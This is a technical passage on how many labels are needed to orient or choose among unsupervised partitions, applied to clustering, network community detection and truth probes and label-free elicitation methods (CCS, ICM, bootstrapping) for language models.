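Detecting a bad partition takes fewer anchors than confirming a good one. If *a* = 0.9, ten anchors split five to five only about 0.15% of the time, so an even split is strong evidence that *a* is well below 0.9. But showing with 95% confidence that a partition is at least 95% right takes 59 anchors that all agree with it.

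### Choosing between two partitions

Suppose two partitions are both correctly oriented, and one matches the true labels exactly. Their *disagreement set* is the set of examples they label differently, and its share of the data is *d*. The partitions agree on every other example, so only ground-truth labels inside the disagreement set help to choose between them.

A random example falls outside this set with probability 1 − *d*, so *n* random labels all miss it with probability

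(1 − *d*)ⁿ

To push this below δ, the number of labels must be at least

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − *d*))

For 95% confidence, that is 59 labels when *d* is 5% and 299 when *d* is 1%, or roughly 3/*d*. By comparison, one random label is enough to orient either partition with at least 95% confidence when *d* is 5%. Ben-David and colleagues use the same calculation for a learner that looks for a cutoff using only labeled data. The learner mislabels more than a given share of the data only if no label lands in the stretch next to the true cutoff that holds that share.

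Usually neither partition is perfect. With two classes, exactly one of the two is right about each example in the disagreement set. Let *q* be the share of the set on which the better partition is right. The difference between the two agreement rates is then

*a*₁ − *a*₂ = *d*(2*q* − 1)

and a vote among labels from the set picks the better partition in the same way that anchors pick an orientation, with *q* in place of *a*. For example, if *d* is 5% and *q* is 75%, the partitions might be 92.5% and 90% right. Nine labels from the disagreement set choose the better one with 95% confidence. Collecting nine such labels by random drawing would take about 180 labels on average.

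It is therefore more efficient to draw labels from the disagreement set, which can be found without labels by comparing the two partitions' outputs. If one partition is exactly right, a single correct label from this set identifies it, compared with 59 or 299 labels drawn at random. These labels show which partition is better but not how good either one is, because they leave out the examples on which the partitions agree.

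The drawback is that someone has to know the correct labels for the disagreement set. Two good partitions tend to agree on easy examples, so this set is likely to contain many of the hard ones. In the worst case, one partition matches the truth and the other matches what people believe, so people get every example in the set wrong.

### Choosing among many partitions

With *M* candidates, of which one is exactly right and each of the others differs from it on at least a share *d* of the examples, random labels must eliminate *M* − 1 wrong partitions. Each of these survives *n* correct labels with probability at most (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities shows that the right one is the only survivor with probability at least 1 − δ if

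*n* ≥ ln((*M* − 1)/δ) / (−ln(1 − *d*))

The table gives the number of random labels that this formula requires for 95% confidence.

| Candidates | *d* = 20% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 24 | 102 | 517 |
| 100 | 35 | 148 | 756 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 194 | 986 |

The number of candidates matters much less than how similar they are. Going from 2 candidates to 1,000 roughly triples the number of labels needed, while reducing *d* from 5% to 1% multiplies it by five.

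If none of the candidates is exactly right, the natural choice is the one that agrees with the most labels. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that its agreement rate is within ε of the best candidate's if

*n* ≥ 2 ln(2*M*/δ) / ε²

For 100 candidates, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 6,600 labels. The bound is cautious, but that does not explain the change from 1/*d* to 1/ε². The change arises because a single label can rule out a candidate when another is perfect, but when all of them make mistakes, they have to be compared by how many labels each gets right.

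Selecting the partition that agrees with the most labels also makes it look better than it is. Suppose 100 partitions are all worthless, with *a* = ½, and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one agrees with nine or more of ten labels is 66%, or 89% if the person choosing can also reverse each partition. Agreement with nine of ten labels is therefore good evidence about a partition fixed in advance but very weak evidence about the best of 100. The selected partition needs to be tested on fresh labels.

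Someone who can choose which examples to label should pick those on which the remaining candidate partitions are most evenly divided. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so choosing among 100 takes at least seven labels. It can take as many as 99 if each wrong partition differs from the right one on its own separate set of examples, because each label then eliminates only one wrong partition.

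### An experiment with 23,040 models

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested selection on a large scale. They studied methods for learning disentangled representations of images, in which separate coordinates track separate factors such as an object's shape, size and position. Earlier work had proved that unsupervised learning cannot find such representations without further assumptions. In practice, training the same method several times gives some good representations and some bad ones, which are hard to tell apart without labels.

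The researchers used four unsupervised methods and four image collections whose underlying factors are fully known. For each combination they trained groups of 36 models, using six settings of the method with six random seeds each. They used either 100 or 1,000 labeled images to choose the best model in each group. Each label gave the value of every factor in the image, so it carried more information than a true-or-false answer. Even so, 100 labeled images were at most 0.5% of any collection.

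The researchers used the labels only to compute a score, and they compared three such scores. The first, the mutual information gap, measures how much information each coordinate carries about each factor. For each factor, it then takes the difference between the most informative coordinate and the second most informative. The difference is large if one coordinate tracks the factor and the others don't. The second score, DCI Disentanglement, has a similar purpose. The third, SAP, requires training a classifier to predict each factor from each coordinate.

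To check the choices, Locatello and colleagues compared each score's ranking of the models with rankings based on 10,000 further examples. With 100 labels, the first two scores generally agreed well with most of these rankings. SAP did much worse, probably because 100 images are too few to train the classifiers. One of the collections shows 183 different cars, so most of them would have no labeled image. With 1,000 labels, SAP improved a good deal and the other two only slightly.

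They repeated the test with three kinds of imprecise label, to imitate someone working quickly:

- Coarse labels put each factor into at most five bins. This did no harm, and it made SAP more reliable because its classifiers had fewer values to distinguish.
- Noisy labels replaced each value with a random one 10% of the time. This made only a slight difference.
- Partial labels gave only two of the factors. The rankings still agreed well with the test results, but less so than with the other kinds of label.

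Locatello and colleagues conclude that it is better to label more factors coarsely than fewer factors precisely.

These results fit the disagreement-set calculation, although the scores are not agreement rates. If each wrong candidate out of 36 differed from the right one on 20% of the data, 30 random labels would be enough to identify the right one with 95% confidence. If each differed on only 1%, it would take 652. The models in the experiment varied widely in quality, so rough labels could separate the good ones from the bad.

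Selection is limited to the models that unsupervised training has already produced. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained another 28,800 models, using 90% of the labels for training and the other 10% to choose among the results. This approach beat selection alone in 70.5% of comparisons with 100 exact labels, 67.5% with noisy labels, and 64.8% with coarse ones. The two approaches tied with partial labels. Models trained only on the labeled images did worse than both.

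### When labels help to find the groups

When unlabeled data contain only weak evidence of the groups, a few labels can help to find them. The standard example is community detection, which tries to divide a network into groups using its links. Researchers often study it with the stochastic block model, which generates random networks of *N* nodes divided into *k* equal groups. Two nodes are linked with probability *A*/*N* if they are in the same group and *B*/*N* if they are in different groups.

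When there are two groups, an algorithm can find a partition that is better than guessing if

(*A* − *B*)² > 2(*A* + *B*)

and no algorithm can do so if the left side is smaller. For example, if nodes have three links on average, a node must have more than about 2.4 links within its own group and fewer than about 0.6 to the other. With a weaker pattern than that, even an enormous network does not reveal the groups.

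Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014), in *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, studied the effect of revealing the true groups of a small share of the nodes. They used belief propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly updates each node's estimated group from its neighbors' estimates. With two groups, revealing any fixed share of the nodes removes the threshold, and accuracy rises smoothly as the pattern of links gets stronger.

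Kanade, Mossel and Schramm (2014), in *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models*, prove that below the threshold this benefit vanishes as the revealed share goes to zero. The two results are compatible. Below the threshold, a revealed node provides some information about nearby nodes, but that information fades quickly with distance. If most nodes have no revealed node nearby, their groups stay as uncertain as before. Above the threshold, an algorithm can already find the groups, and a vanishing share of labels is enough to name them.

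With more than four groups, and for some strengths of the pattern, an exhaustive search would identify a good partition by its higher likelihood, but an algorithm that starts from random guesses has almost no chance of reaching it. Revealing more labels makes little difference until the share of labeled nodes reaches a critical level. The information then spreads through the whole network and accuracy jumps.

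Zhang and colleagues study this in networks with five groups, where linked nodes always belong to different groups. Without labels, belief propagation succeeds only if nodes have more than 16 links on average. Revealing some nodes' labels lowers that threshold, and once about 6% are known, accuracy changes smoothly instead of jumping. In the simulated networks of 100,000 nodes, that is 6,000 labels. The number of labels needed to help find the groups can grow with the network, unlike the number needed to name them.

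Kanade and colleagues show that revealed labels are especially useful when there are many groups. Their algorithm looks at the revealed nodes a fixed number of links away from a given node. If two of them belong to the same group and the paths from them first meet at the given node, it assigns the node to that group. Such a match would often be a coincidence with two groups, but it is strong evidence with thousands. For any fixed share of revealed nodes, the method beats guessing if the number of groups is large enough and *A* − *B* exceeds *k* by some fixed proportion. This includes cases where researchers believe no efficient algorithm could find the groups without labels.

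Zhang and colleagues also tested two real networks where labels were needed to favor the correct partition over a competing one. One consists of 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election, which people had classified as liberal or conservative. As in the example with short and long statements, the political division isn't the one that best fits the unlabeled data. The standard block model fits the links best when it separates blogs with many links from blogs with few.

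As the researchers revealed more labels, the algorithm switched to the political division, and the smaller group grew from about 30% of the blogs to 47%. The same thing happened in a friendship network of the 34 members of a karate club that had split into two factions. In both networks, revealing labels changed the partition, which a vote over the original groups could not have done.

A better model can make those extra labels unnecessary. The degree-corrected block model allows some members of a group to have many more links than others, so it doesn't have to put popular and obscure blogs in different groups. On the blog network, it recovers the political division with high accuracy from the links alone, and labels are needed only to show which group is liberal.

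## Fixing which side means true in a language model

Like the better model of the political blogs, a truth probe may separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is which. A prompt that calls for the word "True" or "False" rarely has this problem, because the model learned during pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text, how people use those words.

### Contrast-consistent search

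Burns and colleagues named their probing method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from yes-or-no questions without answers and has four steps:

1. Write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For "Are cats mammals?" the first version is true and the second is false, but nothing in the data marks them as such. Call the two versions *x*⁺ and *x*⁻.
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text.
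3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe could simply learn to recognize the last word.
4. Train a probe that converts each normalized activation into a probability *p* that the version is true. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

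If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities for the two versions, the training loss for a question is

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, or how close the probabilities of a statement and its negation come to adding up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities toward 0. The second term alone would allow a probability of 0 for everything, but the sum of the two terms is zero only when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0. The method answers "yes" to a question if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above one half.

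Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Prompting the same models gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Adding a misleading passage before each question lowered one model's prompted accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

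### Why the loss has no preferred side

Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* everywhere turns the two terms of the loss into

((1 − *p*⁺) + (1 − *p*⁻) − 1)² = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)²

min(1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)² = (1 − max(*p*⁺, *p*⁻))² = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first line always holds. The last step of the second line requires *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ to add up to exactly 1. In a well-trained probe they nearly do, so its reversed copy has nearly the same loss. The small difference depends on whether the two probabilities add up to slightly more or slightly less than 1, which isn't evidence of which side means true.

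Training can reach the reversed copy of a probe as easily as the original. Changing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns *p* into 1 − *p*. Burns and colleagues start each probe from random weights, train it ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, so we expect about half of the probes to be reversed.

In their experiments, a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, as good as probes trained on each dataset separately. This suggests that one direction inside the model serves many tasks. But they chose the better-scoring sign for each test set separately, so the result doesn't show that the sign stays the same from one task to the next. Labels for a few easy reviews might therefore not orient the probe for every task.

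### How many anchors a probe needs

Someone who knows the answers to a few questions can orient the probe by majority vote. The table treats each probe's reported accuracy as its agreement rate *a* and gives the exact number of random, correct anchors needed. The last three rows use CCS probes that Wen and colleagues trained on harder tasks. The GSM8K task is to judge solutions to grade-school math problems, the TruthfulQA task is to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

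| Probe | Accuracy | Anchors for 95% confidence | Anchors for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA model, ten datasets | 82.1% | 5 | 11 |
| Average of five models, ten datasets | 71.2% | 15 | 27 |
| GSM8K | 67% | 23 | 45 |
| TruthfulQA | 63% | 39 | 77 |
| Alpaca | 53% | about 750 | about 1,500 |

For the average probe, you can use fewer labels by labeling one question at a time and stopping once one orientation leads by four votes. This takes about nine labels on average and picks the wrong sign 2.6% of the time.

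The Alpaca probe is probably not worth orienting, because its accuracy of 53% is weak evidence that it has found anything. Wen and colleagues reported the accuracy for the best layer of the network and the better direction. On a test set of 933 examples, a probe that guesses at random averages about 51.3% in its better direction, and choosing the best of many layers raises that average further.

### Orienting a probe without human labels

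Burns and colleagues suggest that logic could orient a probe, because "and" and "or" treat truth and falsehood differently. Swapping "true" and "false" turns the rules for "and" into the rules for "or", but it leaves the rules for "not" unchanged, which is why a loss built on negation has a sign ambiguity.

Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" in different groups. If that split is correct, exactly one statement is true, so "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Joining the statements with "or" instead gives a sentence that must be true, which identifies the true group.

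They describe this as possible in principle if the model can evaluate such combinations, but report no test of it. A rough calculation suggests that it could work with an imperfect probe. If the probe is 71.2% accurate on both simple and combined statements, and its mistakes are independent, each "and" sentence points to the right orientation about 62.5% of the time. A majority vote over about 41 sentences would then give 95% confidence, and nobody would have to check any of them. But if the probe reacts to the word "and" itself, all the votes share the same error, and adding more won't help.

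The model's own answers could also be used to decide which side means true. If prompted answers are right 67.2% of the time, a probe is right 71.2% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the two agree on about 57% of questions. Over 400 questions, that is enough to find the right sign more than 99% of the time. But a model whose answers were mostly false would orient the probe backwards, and Burns and colleagues designed CCS for cases where a model's answers may be unreliable.

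### When the labels are words

Prompting relies on pretraining to fix which side means true. A prompt can end with "I think this claim is", and the method then compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False". Pretraining text contains many statements that people called true or false. These act as anchor labels, so prompting needs no new ones.

Reversing the labels in a prompt shows how firmly these meanings are fixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters a few labeled examples before each question. The labels were correct in one condition and consistently reversed in the other, so that positive reviews were labeled "NEG". The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the five two-class tasks, measured against the correct labels in both conditions.

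| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

Eight examples with reversed labels lowered the model's accuracy on the film reviews to roughly one half. If the model had treated "POS" and "NEG" as arbitrary names, the examples would have reversed its answers, as they would reverse a majority vote over a fixed partition, and accuracy would have dropped to around 8%. The reversed examples therefore disrupted the usual meaning of the labels without replacing it.

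Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meanings of label words in models of this size. The evidence for "cannot" is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's main measure was zero in every test, but it counts predictions that match both the correct label and the reversed one, so it would be zero for any model. The tests also stopped at eight examples, while accuracy was still falling. On the two film-review tasks, one reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Krishna Kumar notes that earlier experiments with models the size of GPT-3 eventually produced reversed answers.

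The duplicate-question task was the only one in which reversed examples raised accuracy, from 40.6% to 71.6%. Those examples must have helped in some way other than by giving the correct orientation.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues built a method on label words, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

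α × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

ICM calculates each term of the sum by putting the other labeled examples in a prompt and reading the probability the model assigns to label *y*ᵢ. The constant α, usually 50, sets the relative weight of the two parts.

The claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" each have an opposite. Labeling both claims true and both opposites false gives a high score, because each label fits the concept of harmlessness implied by the others. Accepting one claim and rejecting the other gives a lower score.

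Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all the same. Logical constraints rule this out on tasks where it would otherwise happen. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the stated rule is that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. For Alpaca, two replies cannot each be better than the other.

The search works as follows:

1. Label eight randomly chosen examples at random.
2. Pick another example, favoring those that share a constraint with an example that already has a label.
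3. Give it the label that the model considers more probable given the others, and resolve any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2. The search can return to earlier examples and correct them.

Starting with eight examples is a compromise. Starting with none gave near-random results, and starting with random labels for the whole dataset often trapped the search in a poor solution.

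ICM starts from random labels, yet it doesn't end up with everything reversed half the time. If "True" and "False" were arbitrary symbols, a complete set of labels and its reverse would be equally predictable. Wen and colleagues tested the worst case on TruthfulQA by making all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. If the two labelings had been equally predictable, the search would probably have produced mostly reversed labels, so the orientation must have come from something other than the starting labels.

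The orientation most likely comes from the meaning of the words, and even a slight preference for the correct labels is enough when it adds up over many examples. If a model gives each of 100 correct labels a probability of 52% and each reversed label 48%, the whole correct set is about 3,000 times as probable as its reverse.

Some constraints can also fix which side means true. If a math problem has three different proposed answers, at most one is true. Reversing a correct set of labels would leave at least two answers labeled true, which breaks the rule. The Alpaca rule can't fix the orientation, because reversing the labels on "A is better" and "B is better" still leaves exactly one of them labeled true.

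The next table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on ICM's labels with that of CCS and of models trained on external labels. For Alpaca, each external label came from one human annotator, while each test label was the majority view of four.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

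A faster version of ICM also labeled 5,000 pairs of replies. A reward model (a program that scores replies) trained on those labels was then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

### Why coherent mistakes do less harm

ICM's labels contain errors, but these seem to do less damage than random errors. Wen and colleagues found that labels with the same share of errors, scattered at random, were much worse as examples for prompting.

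Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same pattern when they used ICM to predict how people in a given country or political group answer opinion surveys. With Llama-3.1-70B, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on a survey covering 13 countries, compared with 71.2% for correct labels. Labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent scored about eight points lower, no better than using no examples.

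A likely reason is that ICM's mistakes still follow a concept the model has learned, so the examples are consistent with a single task. Scattered mistakes suggest that the labels follow some other rule, or none. An agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show how useful a set of labels will be for training.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model, which is closely related to ICM's score. The most coherent set need not contain the most popular individual answers. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries, with 35% of people choosing each. But only 17.5%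 choose both, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the accuracy guarantee weakens as the correct answers become less probable under the pretrained model. They call the full process semi-supervised because the supervision comes from what the model already learned from its pretraining text.

That supervision is missing in the earlier example of the reader who prefers poems about the sun, where ICM did no better than chance. A person would have to convey the preference with examples. Suppose the model considers 1,000 possible preferences, and each wrong one disagrees with the right one on half the pairs of poems. By the earlier formula for choosing among many partitions, 15 random labels would identify the right one with 95% confidence. That is still a small number, but the labels would be selecting a preference rather than orienting a labeling, and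 this works only if a preference for the sun is among the candidates.

### How much simpler methods achieve

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM account for its results. It compared several simple methods with prompting and training on correct labels, using the same datasets as ICM and similar settings.

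The simplest method puts examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example worked much better than none, and brought accuracy within one percentage point of that with correctly labeled examples. On GSM8K, four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%, and adding more didn't help. Adding more correctly labeled examples kept raising accuracy, to about 68% with 16.

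Bootstrapping closed much of that gap. The procedure has three rounds:

1. The model labels a random set of examples without seeing any labeled ones.
2. Eight of these predictions, half "True" and half "False", serve as examples in the prompts for labeling a new set.
3. Predictions from the second round serve as examples in longer prompts, with up to 128 of them at a time.

Getting much improvement on GSM8K took at least two rounds of predictions. Further rounds added one or two points at most. Starting with randomly labeled examples instead of none made little difference. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA after one round but added little in later rounds.

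The best simple method combined bootstrapping with logical consistency. For each math problem, for example, it marked a solution as true only if it gave the answer the model was most confident in. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained model without examples and the result with correct labels on GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA.

| Method | With prompting | With fine-tuning |
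|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping and consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

(Fine-tuning means further training of the model. In the "random labels" row, the model trained on predictions it made after seeing randomly labeled examples, not on the random labels themselves.)

The TruthfulQA results deserve less weight because, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out, the consistency rule used there is derived from the correct answers. The rule, which they adopted from Wen and colleagues' experiments, requires answers to the same question to get the same predicted label if they have the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that isn't a national capital, and its proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires these three to get the same label, so if the model recognizes that one is obviously false, it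 gets the others right as well. The rule therefore reveals a good deal about how the answers divide into two groups, though not which group is true.

The simple methods fell behind training on correct labels when the training data increased from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Using one fixed set of predicted labels prevented the collapse but brought no improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale.

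They also failed to reproduce ICM's results, despite using the published code and settings that its authors confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled a batch of 256 examples. On a task about bloggers' gender, it rose to about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

On Alpaca, accuracy fell from 75% to 46%, which is close to guessing, so the labels no longer separated the two classes. Reversing the labels would have given 25%. Without ground-truth labels, nobody can tell when to stop such a search. Ground-truth labels for about 30 randomly chosen examples would distinguish a 75% labeling from a 46% one with about 95% confidence, although repeated checks would need more.

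Computing time is another reason to prefer the simple methods. The number of times ICM has to run the model grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### Format, orientation or content

An example in a prompt can convey the format of the task, the orientation of the labels, or new information about which answers are right. Random labels help separate these because they favor neither orientation on average and contain no information about the answers. The gain on Alpaca must therefore come from the rest of the example, which shows the model what kind of text to judge and which words to answer with.

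Small formatting details affect these results. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models normally treat the space before a word as part of the word, so text that ends in a space usually continues with a number. Shrivastava and colleagues found that removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labeled examples.

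On some tasks, correct labels in a prompt help beyond showing the format. On GSM8K, the model scored about seven points higher with correct labels than with random ones. On the blogger task, random labels made the model do worse than no examples, while one round of bootstrapping matched correct labels. But since the model's own predictions can largely replace the correct labels, most of what the labels add is information the model already has. They make it clearer which of its concepts the task calls for.

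By contrast, the 10 points gained from a large set of 30,000 correct labels probably reflect new skills, as Shrivastava and colleagues suggest. Wen and colleagues' reward models fit this explanation. Most of them were close to chance on two difficult test sets, but the version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

Most of the evidence about orientation comes from tests with reversed labels. Small models did not adopt a reversed meaning after eight examples, and ICM recovered from a start with only wrong labels. People may therefore not need to supply any anchors for familiar words and tasks. But the datasets were favorable. Unlike the political statements that Canavan and colleagues used, they had objective answers, roughly balanced classes and no feature more prominent than the truth.

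### Adding a few labels to label-free training

Mahbub and colleagues tried adding human answers to ICM for the three countries where it did worst. In each of four runs per country, they found the survey question whose label was least certain, fixed its label to the correct answer, and ran the search again. They compared this with two other ways of choosing the question. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

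| How they chose the question | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain under ICM | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Active learning | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

For Nigeria, accuracy rose by more than 30 points with a single human answer per run. Correcting one question can't account for a gain that large, so the answer must have helped select the partition by leading the search to a different set of labels. This may be why the least certain question worked best here, even though such questions are poor guides to which side means true.

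However, the size of the effect is doubtful because every search used the same random seed. The Nigeria figures are also hard to explain. With a randomly chosen question, 79% of ICM's labels were correct, yet using them as examples gave only 42% accuracy on new questions.

Researchers have also combined small labeled sets with label-free reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning by having it write several solutions to a problem and rewarding those whose final answer is correct. When the correct answer isn't known, a common substitute is to reward the answer that most of the solutions reach. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake, and even more of the solutions reach it in the next round.

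*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 math problems with known answers to decide which of 3,000 other problems to trust. Over the course of training, the method tracks how often the model solves each labeled problem and how often its solutions to each unlabeled problem agree with the majority answer. After a first phase that uses only labeled problems, training includes an unlabeled problem only if its curve closely resembles the average curve of the problems already trusted.

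The table gives the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on six sets of math problems.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabeled | Best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labeled | Standard training | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labeled, 3,000 unlabeled | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labeled, 3,000 unlabeled | TRAPO | 42.6% |
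| 4,000 labeled | Standard training | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labeled, 12,000 unlabeled | TRAPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labeled | Standard training | 45.5% |

A thousand labels alone did better than 45,000 problems without labels. Simply mixing the two kinds of training added only 0.6 points to that, while using the labels to choose among the unlabeled problems added 3.2. With 4,000 labels, TRAPO matched the average result of training on all 45,000. (The abstract claims a higher score on every benchmark, but the detailed results show lower scores on two of the six.)

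These labels show what learning looks like when the majority answer is right, which helps identify the problems where that answer can be trusted. They can also keep training stable. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, label-free training collapsed within tens of steps, while TRAPO kept improving. The labels do not act as anchors, because a math problem has many possible wrong answers and so there is no reversed labeling to rule out.

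Later methods aim to make better use of the labeled problems. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) model how correct and incorrect solutions differ on labeled problems, then use the result to judge the rewards the language model gives itself on unlabeled problems. They report a 4.1% gain over the strongest competing methods and, with 10% of the labels, better results than full supervision. The method in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) decides during training which problems people should label and uses the model's majority answers for the rest.

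## When the anchor labels come from people who can be wrong

The label counts given so far are for anchor labels that are all correct. But people make mistakes, and unsupervised elicitation is meant for tasks on which they make many. If the mistakes are random, collecting more labels compensates for them. Mistakes that many people share are harder to deal with, because they can make the labels fit a wrong partition better than the right one.

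### Random mistakes cost extra labels

Suppose each anchor label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of the question and of the other labels. A vote favors the correct orientation if the partition and the label are both right about the example, or if both are wrong about it. The probability of this is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = ½ + (*a* − ½)(1 − 2*e*)

With perfect labels, each vote's lead over chance is *a* − ½. A label error rate of *e* multiplies that lead by 1 − 2*e*. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)². That factor is about 2.8 when 20% of the labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong. The table gives the exact number of random anchors needed for 95% confidence.

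| Wrong labels | Partition with *a* = 0.9 | Partition with *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 11 | 29 |
| 40% | 105 | 269 |

The exact number of labels needed rises somewhat faster than the formula predicts, because errors also make the votes more variable. But people can still orient a good partition if they are right more often than not. Someone who is right about only 60% of questions can do it with about a hundred labels.

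Asking several people the same question also helps, but it is less efficient than asking new questions. If three people each have a 20% error rate and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Five questions are then enough for the better partition in the table, but they require 15 answers instead of 11.

Random mistakes do little damage to selection either, because they don't favor any particular rival partition. If one partition is exactly right and 20% of labels are wrong, a label from the disagreement set matches the right partition 80% of the time. Seven such labels are enough to pick it with more than 95% confidence.

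### Shared mistakes favor the wrong partition

People share many of their mistakes. If most people believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, asking more people produces the same wrong answer.

The *human-belief labeling* marks as true whatever people would judge true, including their mistakes. Suppose people are wrong about 10% of questions, always the same ones, and an unsupervised method has found both this labeling and the true one. If people then answer 30 randomly drawn questions, the human-belief labeling matches all 30 answers by definition. The true labeling conflicts with three of them on average, and has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of conflicting with at least one. Whenever it does, choosing the labeling that matches more answers selects the human-belief labeling. Otherwise the two tie.

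If someone verifies the 30 answers independently, the same calculation favors the truth. (It is the formula for missing a disagreement set, with *d* = 10%.)

| Where the 30 labels come from | Chance that they contradict the true labeling | Chance that they contradict the human-belief labeling |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers to random questions | 96% | 0% |
| Verified answers to random questions | 0% | 96% |
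| Questions that people get right | 0% | 0% |

Collecting more human answers makes the problem worse. Suppose someone wrongly treats the annotators' mistakes as random, with an error rate of 10%. Each conflict then multiplies the odds favoring the human-belief labeling over the true one by nine. Three conflicts give odds of 729 to 1 in favor of the wrong labeling. With 100 answers and ten conflicts, the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1.

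A person who knows the annotators' error rate could be suspicious of a labeling that matches all their answers. If people are wrong 10% of the time, the true labeling would match all 30 answers only about 4% of the time. But this only counts against the human-belief labeling. Any labeling that differs from people's answers on about 10% of questions would look plausible, whichever questions those are.

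The same 30 answers are enough to orient either partition. About nine in ten agree with the correct orientation of the true partition, and all agree with the correct orientation of the human-belief partition. The mistakes matter only when we use the labels to choose between the two partitions.

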